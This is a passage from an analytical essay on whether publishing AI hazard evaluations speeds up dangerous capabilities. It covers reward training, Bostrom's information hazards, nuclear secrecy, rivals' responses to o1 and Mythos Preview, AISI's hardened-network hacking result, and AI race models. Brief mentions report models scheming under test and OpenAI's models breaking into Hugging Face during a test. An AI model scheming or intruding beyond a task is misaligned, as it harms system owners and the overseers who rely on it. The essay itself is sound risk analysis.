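Training by reward may also explain rising hazard scores. It is easiest when software can check the answer, as it can for most hacking and machine learning tests. Epoch AI points out that programming and mathematics are natural targets for such training, and that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Models might therefore have improved quickly at hacking and machine learning even if nobody had published a hazard test.

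Progress in mathematics supports this explanation. Models have made large gains in mathematics even though safety frameworks don't treat it as a dangerous capability, so an ability can improve fast without hazard tests. But mathematics has plenty of public benchmarks, so its progress doesn't show whether an ability can improve fast without any public tests.

METR's November update included work that software can't score. In one exercise, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR did rate recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably a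 design can be barely acceptable without METR wanting to use it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends in work that software can't score to remain hard to establish.

Results from ordinary work show a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its benchmark index. OpenAI's November follow-up to its September report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), found that the company's models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

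Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated from benchmark scores that the best models in September should have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from its internal work, which was therefore about 12 minutes. The ratio probably exaggerates the difference in ability because, as some of Naam's critics pointed out, real requests are sometimes unclear or impossible. If more than a fifth of even the shortest requests are impossible, no model can succeed 80% of the time at any length. Naam also had to convert scores from one index into METR's measure. But even a much smaller gap would mean that benchmark scores overstate how quickly AI is taking over research.

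The pattern fits the automatic-checking explanation quite well. Models are strongest where software can score the work, whether or not anyone considers the skill dangerous, and weaker where a person has to judge. This makes realistic hazard tests with reliable automatic graders more worrying, because they give developers what they need for training. Publishing such a test adds little if developers already have graders for the skill, as they do for ordinary programming, but if they have none, it may cause a slowly improving skill to improve quickly.

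Chan and colleagues expect safety research to be harder to speed up because safety is more difficult to measure. If they are right, difficulty of measurement presumably holds back some dangerous abilities too, and evaluators who learn to measure those abilities will remove that obstacle. METR's exercise in evaluation design is relatively harmless in this respect because it depended on the time of METR's own researchers, and a developer can't easily use a few busy specialists to grade the thousands of attempts that training requires.

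### Scores in launches

Hazard scores can most easily serve as advertising in cybersecurity. Cybench, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2024, consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. At first, the best model solved 17.5% of them unaided. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them given many attempts, and said the model had saturated the company's cybersecurity tests. That month, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.3-Codex listed the model's score on hacking competition challenges in the same table as its programming scores, where a customer would naturally read a higher number as better.

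*The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 was new, argues that developers benefit from alarming results, because a company that wants people to believe it is close to artificial general intelligence gains when testers find that its model can scheme. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature. Journalists and social media add to the pressure, since a model that does something frightening 1% of the time makes nearly as good a headline as one that does it half the time.

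Companies also have honest reasons to publish such scores. They have promised to in their frameworks, California requires them to publish summaries, and a security firm deciding whether to use a model needs to know what it can do. A company may also feature a score that it didn't aim for during training. Launch announcements are therefore good evidence that high hazard scores have commercial value, but much weaker evidence that developers train models to achieve them.

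### Biology and the reverse case

Tests for biological hazards have less commercial appeal. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and others presented in April 2025, asks about practical problems in virology lab work. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. SecureBio and its collaborators did not release the questions to the general public. Companies report scores on the test mainly in the safety sections of their documentation, where a high score suggests that the model needs more safeguards.

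*Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril* (Listwan, 2025) argues that this difference is general. Most benchmarks cover commercially valuable abilities, such as programming, and companies try hard to do well on them. Tests of dangerous abilities are rarer, partly because companies may not want to draw attention to those abilities and partly because the abilities are hard to define and measure. This description still fits persuasion and biological weapons, but by 2026 it no longer fit hacking or the automation of research.

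Some biological evaluations would be poor training targets even for a developer who wanted to use them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. They would compare people with the model, people without it, and the model alone, all on safe substitute tasks. The increase is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it, so a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with the model. Such a study can take months to plan, run and analyse. This is inconvenient for safety teams, but it also makes the trials safer to publish, because no developer could use them to check every small change to a model.

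Unlike MLE-bench, LAB-Bench began as a development goal and later became a source of hazard tests. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, released it in 2024 to measure whether models could help biologists with practical work such as reading papers and planning experiments. Safety testers then adopted parts of it, including ProtocolQA, which OpenAI rewrote for its test of o3. High scores, which FutureHouse wanted, now also counted as evidence of possible danger.

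The questions were the same in both uses, and a developer could not tell from them whether a good result was a reason to be pleased or worried. A policy that restricted only tests labelled as hazard evaluations would not have applied to LAB-Bench, but extending it to every test of hazardous knowledge would have restricted a large part of ordinary scientific benchmarking. The commercial value of a skill and the quality of developers' existing measures of it are better predictors of whether developers will use a test as a goal than the test's label.

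### What the developers would have measured anyway

OpenAI lists writing evaluations, designing improvements and finding bugs among the steps in its research process, and says that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. This supports the claim that developers need good measures, and it also means that they employ people to produce them.

Even so, developers also adopt outside measures. OpenAI and Anthropic now both track their progress with their own versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI created. This weakens the argument that companies with plenty of internal tests have no use for outside ones. It doesn't show that they use hazard tests in the same way, because the index combines scores on many ordinary benchmarks.

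A more serious problem with blaming hazard tests is that general progress may also raise hazard scores. Because safety scores tend to follow general capability, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a model's ordinary benchmark scores to predict how much it would help someone cause harm, and running trials with people only as occasional checks. If those predictions are accurate, a developer could raise a hazard score substantially by training for ordinary benchmarks, without seeing the hazard test.

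### Telling cause from coincidence

Scores could rise because developers trained for the test, because they trained for something similar, because models improved in general, or because testers became better at elicitation, and the rise alone doesn't show which. Evaluators also build tests for abilities that they expect to improve soon, so we would expect fast progress after publication even if publication had no effect.

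A gap between a model's scores on public and private tasks suggests that its developer trained on the public ones. METR could look for such a gap because it published RE-Bench and keeps other tasks private, though RE-Bench's seven tasks are too few to show a small one. Equal progress on both sets doesn't rule out that the test sped up the capability, because the developer may have trained for the underlying skill, which is the case that matters most for safety.

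To detect that case, researchers need a second skill that is just as valuable and as easy for software to check, but has no published hazard test. They would measure both skills with private tasks. Suppose that models start at 20% on both skills, and a year later score 60% on the skill with a published test and 50% on the other. If progress was steady, they reached 50% on the first skill after nine months, so the estimated acceleration is three months.

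The estimate would be too low if training for the first skill also improved the second, which is likely for skills as closely related as two kinds of hacking. It would be too high if evaluators had picked the first skill because it was already about to improve quickly. An evaluator could avoid the second error by preparing private tests for several similar skills and choosing at random which to publish first. This would require little beyond the extra tests, but the evaluator would have to set it up before publishing any of them and keep the rest secret long enough to see a difference.

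## Does showing that something is possible speed up others?

A rival can learn from an evaluation without seeing its tasks, because the result is evidence that the ability is achievable. If a new ability would earn a company *V* and the attempt would cost *c*, the attempt is profitable on average when the chance of success is above *c*/*V*. For an ability that would earn $1 billion and an attempt that would cost $300 million, that threshold is 30%. Somebody else's credible demonstration can change the company's decision if its engineers think the chance is 20%, but it changes very little if they already think it is 90%.

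A result can also narrow the search. Suppose exactly one of ten approaches works and each costs $50 million to try. A company that tries them in random order will need 5.5 attempts on average and spend $275 million. If a result rules out seven of the ten, the average falls to two attempts, or $100 million. A result also helps engineers justify the spending to the people who control the budget, who may be more doubtful than the engineers are.

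### Bostrom's information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classified these hazards by how the information travels and by its effect. At least nine of his types apply to evaluations.

| Type | What creates the risk | Example from an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
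| Data hazard | Specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence | A working attack on a browser |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | The news that a model broke into a hardened network unaided |
| Attention hazard | Attention to a potent idea that is already public | A benchmark that singles out one kind of attack |
| Template hazard | An example that others can imitate | The way testers organised a team of agents |
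| Signaling hazard | What a message reveals about its sender | A company's statement that its model is too dangerous to release |
| Evocation hazard | A vivid presentation that provokes a reaction | A film of an attack in place of a table of scores |
| Competitiveness hazard | A competitor that becomes stronger | Clues to how a company trained its model |
| Enemy hazard | An enemy that becomes stronger | Proof to a hostile state that automated hacking works |
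| Development hazard | Progress that creates harmful abilities, whoever is competing | Findings on how to automate AI research |

A result published without its methods is mainly an idea hazard. Bostrom wrote that a general idea may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer" needs, and that merely demonstrating something can make replication more likely. The developer's preparation matters a great deal, because a group that can't train a comparable model gains little from news that a model can break into networks, except a reason to steal or rent one.

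The attention hazard exists even when no one doubts that an ability is feasible. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options and must find the best ones, so a list of the abilities that worry experts most helps them narrow the search. Bostrom didn't try to estimate how common or serious any of these hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of information.

### Fission, silence and Hiroshima

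In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about possibly keeping some fission research secret. If splitting uranium released enough neutrons, a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, would be possible. Joliot's group published its measurements in *Nature* that spring, so physicists everywhere had the basic idea before the war.

American physicists began to hold back papers on fission in 1940, and their absence was easy to notice. During the war, TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications, and that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so much new research was secret.

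Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he was serving as a lieutenant in 1942 when he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one.

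Bayes' theorem shows when an inference like Flyorov's is sound. Suppose he had thought there was a 20% chance of a Western bomb programme, and that relevant papers would disappear from journals with a probability of 90% if there was one and 10% if there wasn't. Their disappearance would then have raised his estimate to 69%. If it had been equally likely either way, he would have learned nothing from it. Withholding reveals information when it departs from normal practice, so an evaluator who always withholds the same kinds of detail reveals less than one who starts withholding after an alarming result. Bostrom similarly argues that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and invest more in it.

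It is less clear that Flyorov's letter changed much. Soviet spies had been passing on British reports about a bomb since 1941, and the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had already urged the Soviet government to start a military programme, despite strong criticism from leading scientists in Moscow. In terms of the formula, Maslov and his critics disagreed about whether *p* was high enough to justify the attempt.

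The first use of the bomb settled that argument. The Soviet Union had run only a modest project since 1943. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, who headed the Soviet security agency NKVD, in charge of a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. But Hiroshima also showed that the United States had the weapon and would use it, which would have given even a government that had never doubted the physics a reason to hurry. We therefore can't tell from the Soviet response how much the proof of feasibility contributed.

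The reaction of captured German physicists separates the two causes better, because they had no programme left to speed up. British intelligence was secretly recording them at Farm Hall, an English country house, when they heard reports that a bomb had worked. Werner Heisenberg at first doubted the reports and talked of needing about a ton of uranium-235. Eight days later, he told his colleagues in a lecture that the critical sphere had a radius of only about 6 centimetres, which implies a mass of around 20 kilograms. Historians dispute how much of this he had understood during the war, but the reports at least prompted him to return to the calculation.

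On 12 August 1945, the US government released the Smyth Report, its official history of the atomic bomb project. The report explained which general methods of producing uranium-235 and plutonium had worked, but left out the bomb's design and most of the engineering. In Bostrom's terms, it disclosed ideas but withheld data. It could save another country from pursuing methods that didn't work, and the Soviet Union printed 30,000 copies of a Russian translation.

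The leaders of the Soviet project already knew much of this from espionage. Their first bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to them. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. The Smyth Report was probably most useful to the many scientists and engineers who weren't allowed to see the stolen documents.

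Sources disagree about what spies could still learn after the Smyth Report came out. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* describes the questioning of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in November 1945 as a success that supplied missing information for the bomb. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, and two colleagues examined the questions and answers in 1995 and concluded that Bohr had revealed essentially nothing beyond the report. If they were right, the episode is weak evidence that espionage still helped at that stage, but this doesn't weaken the evidence about earlier leaks.

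Once everyone knew the bomb worked, much of the earlier secrecy lost its purpose. APS News (2024) describes a letter that reached *The Physical Review* in April 1946 and supported publishing research withheld during the war. In an accompanying statement, the army said that "nearly everyone will agree" that much could now be disclosed.

### How soon others matched o1

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely available model that developers had trained to reason at length before answering. Others followed quickly.

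| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| 20 November 2024 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases a preview of its reasoning model R1 |
| Late November 2024 | Alibaba releases a preview of QwQ |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google releases an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases the full R1 for anyone to download |

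DeepSeek reported that R1 answered 79.8% of the questions correctly on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. By its own account, DeepSeek had caught up with o1-preview ten weeks after that model's release, and with the full o1 less than seven weeks after its release.

OpenAI had revealed more than the fact that the model worked. Its announcement included graphs showing that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with more time to think. From these, competitors learned which approach to try and that spending more on it would improve accuracy. OpenAI hid the model's full written reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

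Several other causes could explain the speed. Anyone could use o1-preview, so competitors could try it on their own problems and didn't need to trust OpenAI's scores. They could also have used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. But o1 was a poor source of examples because its full reasoning was hidden. DeepSeek also described training a version called R1-Zero by reward alone, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Text from OpenAI's models could still have entered the base model through ordinary web pages.

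DeepSeek was also working on reasoning before o1-preview came out. In February 2024, seven months earlier, it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. The press had also reported on a reasoning project at OpenAI before the release. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them too, though this is more likely to explain the progress of American competitors than that of DeepSeek, which recruited mostly in China.

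OpenAI's graphs probably persuaded competitors to put more money and staff into a method they were already studying. That could easily have saved them some months, but it is hard to believe it saved years when so many groups succeeded within half a year. What competitors saw was also a product launch and the model's scores in mathematics and programming, so this is only indirect evidence about dangerous capability evaluations. OpenAI had rated o1-preview a medium risk after safety tests, and a competitor would have learned little from that rating beyond what the launch showed.

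### What rivals did after Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to a pure signal that something is possible, because most people couldn't use it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) then reported that, in its own tests, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish AISI's 32-step network attack, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours.

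OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week later. *OpenAI Counters Anthropic's Mythos With GPT-5.4-Cyber Launch* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) and *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) both presented it as a reply. But as Willison noted, its access programme dated from February, and OpenAI had made the model by fine-tuning GPT-5.4 to be more permissive about security work. Mythos Preview may well have influenced the timing of the launch, but it can't account for the underlying ability, which GPT-5.4 already had.

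The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 reached a similar level to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests within weeks. Developing such a model takes months, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before Anthropic's announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI thought the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

The trend was also steep before April. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the time horizon for hacking tasks, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The faster pace in the February estimate therefore can't be a reaction to Mythos Preview.

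OpenAI's June update to GPT-5.5-Cyber is more plausibly a response to the signal. It came eleven weeks after the announcement, which was enough time for OpenAI to decide on some extra training and carry it out. *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (Axios, 2026) reports that the new version rivalled Mythos and scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. But OpenAI was also trying to win business from security companies at the time, which would have been reason enough for the update.

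Models that anyone can download give a rough way to compare the effect of announcing a capability with the effect of releasing a model that has it. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, did about as well on 70 of its narrower hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months earlier. Both of those models were available to customers, so other developers could study them and perhaps distil them. Mythos Preview was much harder to study. If its announcement alone was enough to speed up other developers, open models should have caught up with it just as fast.

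By late July it was still unclear whether they would. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, completed a simulated network attack in government tests, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it couldn't run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The strongest models in the comparison did so in an average of 20. This fits the idea that a product helps imitators more than an announcement does, but attacking V8 is also a harder task. GPT-5.5 complicates the comparison further, because the public could use a version of it with safeguards.

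When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, the model didn't respond to prompts related to distillation, according to *Behold Mythos!*. That precaution protects the model's outputs, but it can't stop others from knowing that such a model exists. If anything, months of restricted access before the release had drawn more attention to its existence, much as censorship drew attention to fission.

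Governments reacted mostly with warnings and defensive work, at least in public. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which British officials used advanced models to look for flaws in the government's public code. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's top intelligence official also voiced concern.

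Martin adds that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the June warning, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. So the visible response by September was mainly defensive. But any government that had started or expanded an offensive programme would have kept quiet about it, and such programmes take time to produce attacks.

### A hardened network for $168

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a result on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The earlier 32-step network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route into it. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute built Zero Energy over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

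Each model started with network access but no account on the network's Windows domains, and had to obtain a stored form of the main administrator's password in the research part of the network. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

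| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All 12 independent runs succeeded, which gives 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under these conditions is above 77%.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent patches. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI noted that better supporting software,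 a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

A rival developer learns from this publication, most importantly, that general-purpose models can break into a well-designed network on their own, which makes further work on general ability look like a good route to hacking skill. AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen on its earlier networks. These details narrow a rival's search a little. An attacker or an intelligence agency may care more about the price, which fell by 61% from one model to the next. Even $429 is little compared with the cost of skilled staff.

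The result also surprised the people who designed the test. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". If well-informed evaluators were surprised, some developers and governments presumably were too, and surprising results should tell others the most about what is possible. Defenders needed to hear the result for the same reason, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

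### Released and unreleased models

AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the launch, and published its results about two weeks after the model went on sale. By then, OpenAI had stated that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and competitors could examine the product. Waiting until after the launch meant that defenders got the results slightly later.

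An evaluation of a public model can still add information that ordinary users can't get. Safeguards hide much of what a model can do, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without them. AISI, which has no product to sell, also reported a success rate and a price. This information can matter to a hesitant government ministry. The published result adds little for a competing AI company, which can run the product on thousands of its own tasks and may try to distil it.

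Before a model is released, the developer's announcement may be the only evidence outsiders have of what it can do. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level almost four weeks before releasing it. If the release would have convinced competitors anyway, the announcement gave them a head start of at most those four weeks. The head start could be much longer if a company keeps a model internal for a year or never releases it. Bostrom's discussion of military research suggests another danger of keeping models internal. If a leader can't keep its work secret once it is more than about one generation ahead of its rivals, pulling further ahead may only speed everyone up.

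The public has no other source of information about unreleased models, so it also loses the most when evaluators say nothing about them. The nuclear case suggests separating the warning from the instructions, as the Smyth Report partly did. An evaluator of an internal model can state the level of danger and the test conditions but leave out working attacks and training methods. Irregular took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. It published that success on the firm's easy challenges had risen from 14% to 63% but omitted technical details of the flaws the model found.

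An evaluator must also be careful about how it marks omissions. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, noted that the most informative evidence about the company's research was missing. Such a note helps readers judge the conclusions, but a competitor can take it as a hint that there is something worth finding. A broad label such as "training methods", used in every report, reveals less than a label that appears only when a company has made a discovery.

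## Does knowing where rivals stand make a race more dangerous?

Even when every developer knows that an ability is possible, test results show who is closest to it. A company that learns a rival is just behind it may drop some safety work to stay ahead, while one that learns it is far behind may decide that hurrying is pointless. Several researchers have built mathematical models of such races to find out which reaction matters more. Their answers depend mostly on how much the rivals mind losing and how likely a small lead is to decide the race.

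### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *μ*. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

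Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, is how much worse a rival's success is than the team's own. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The size of *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. That point will seldom change the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

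Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The expected loss from making the AI more dangerous when the team would have won anyway is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

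If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the same comparison gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Weak teams take more risks because they seldom win and so seldom face the consequences of being careless.

If every capability is public, only the leader's margin Δ over the second team matters. The leader lowers its safety to Δ/*e*, just far enough to make overtaking unattractive to the second team. For example, with *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. The second team could then draw level only by dropping all its precautions, which would make disaster certain, and it does not prefer disaster to losing.

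Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these formulas. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) if *μ* < *en*, otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if *μ* < *en* − *e* + 1, otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n* / ((*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *μ* < *e*, otherwise the same plus (*μ* − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*) |

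Two examples with two teams show that publishing can make things worse or better.

| | Nothing known | Own capability known | Everything public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 1/2 | 7/9 | 2/3 |

In the top row, a team that knows only its own capability *x* sets its safety *s* to *x*/2. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. When everything is public, the leader is completely safe only if it leads by at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races. Its safety averages 7/12, so the risk is 5/12.

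In the bottom row, a team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/1.5. The winner's capability averages 1/3, so its safety averages 2/9. When all teams' capabilities are public, the winner's lead averages 1/6, and dividing that lead by the enmity of 0.5 gives an average safety of 1/3.

The difference arises because danger comes from weak winners when knowledge is private and from close races when it is public. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. If *μ* doubles, the chance that two teams both fall below a given level drops to a quarter, but the chance that they are close together only roughly halves. Publishing is therefore more dangerous when skill matters a lot.

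When *μ* is small and teams know only their own capabilities, every team is weak enough to cut corners, and stronger teams also have to guard against reckless rivals. If capabilities are public, a team can see when it is beaten, and if enmity is low, it would rather let a careful rival win than overtake with a dangerous AI. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, a leader is completely safe once it leads by 0.5, whereas a team that knows only its own capability must reach 1.5. For these two teams, publishing capabilities becomes more dangerous than keeping them private once *μ* exceeds 5/3.

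The model also implies that teams are safest when they don't know even their own capabilities, which would count against running evaluations at all. This conclusion is much weaker than the comparison between private and public knowledge, because the model assumes that a team always knows how safe its AI is and that a more capable AI needs no extra precautions. Those assumptions rule out Christiano's argument that developers who underestimate their AIs take too few precautions.

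The number of teams also matters. With five teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk is 60% with no knowledge, 66.7% with private knowledge and 67.2% with public knowledge. The race is far more dangerous than with two teams, but making private knowledge public adds only half a percentage point.

### When luck can decide the winner

In the 2013 model, the smallest lead wins for certain. That gives a team a large reward for a tiny cut in safety, and real research is less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

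*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The parameter *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. A state that leads by half a point wins 50% of the time if *m* is 0, 62% if it is 1, 95% if it is 6, and almost always if it is 20.

Publishing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the gap it reveals. States compete less when they find they are far apart, because the laggard can't expect to catch up by cutting corners on safety and the leader doesn't need to cut them. If they find they are close, they have more reason to cut corners, because a small gain could decide the race. In simulations with *e* = 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, discovering wide gaps reduced the danger more than discovering narrow ones increased it.

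Two equally capable rivals who know that they are equal show most clearly how luck helps. If both choose safety *s* and one lowers it by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *εm*/4. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, and the extra danger costs *ε*/2. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

*s* = 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1.

With *e* = 0.9, both rivals stay completely safe as long as *m* is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.37 at *m* = 6 and to 0.11 at *m* = 20. In the 2013 model, by contrast, an exact tie leads both teams to drop all precautions. News that a rival has caught up is therefore alarming only if the race is fairly decisive.

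Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them. If enmity is 1, both states contribute equally to safety, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, then their safety is half what it would be if only the winner's precautions mattered. This version fits AI better, because a developer can cause harm without winning the race. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test.

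In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI companies regularly published capability results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict. They also warned against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### From cut corners to earlier arrival

Neither model can show that publishing evaluations makes a capability arrive earlier. Both fix each competitor's capability before the race begins, so nobody can hire more researchers or buy more computing power in response to a rival's score. Competitors can only choose how much safety to give up. Giving up safety may save time in practice, but the models contain no dates and only describe how dangerous a capability is when it arrives.

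Historical examples suggest that beliefs about rivals also change how much countries spend. Albert Einstein had urged Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, but Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. In both cases, accurate information about a weak rival might have slowed the race.

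News of the first satellite, by contrast, sped up a race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months later. The American launch used an Army rocket whose close relative had first flown in 1956, so the news mainly made the government hurry to use something it already had. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it, but they do show that both secrecy and publicity can speed up a race.

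More recent models let competitors choose their speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each pick a speed between 0 and 1 while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. Progress raises a firm's own profits at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*. Starting level with safety, both firms do worse by racing than by keeping pace with safety if the effective yearly risk of disaster is above

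(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If full-speed progress by both firms would raise profits by 10% a year and *g* is 0.5, the cutoff is 5% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when each firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for some time, because a firm may be tempted to race in secret. The longer the delay, the larger the lead it can build before its rival notices and responds. In this model, publishing internal capabilities makes it easier for firms to go slowly. But if the risk of disaster is low enough, firms race even when they can see each other's capabilities.

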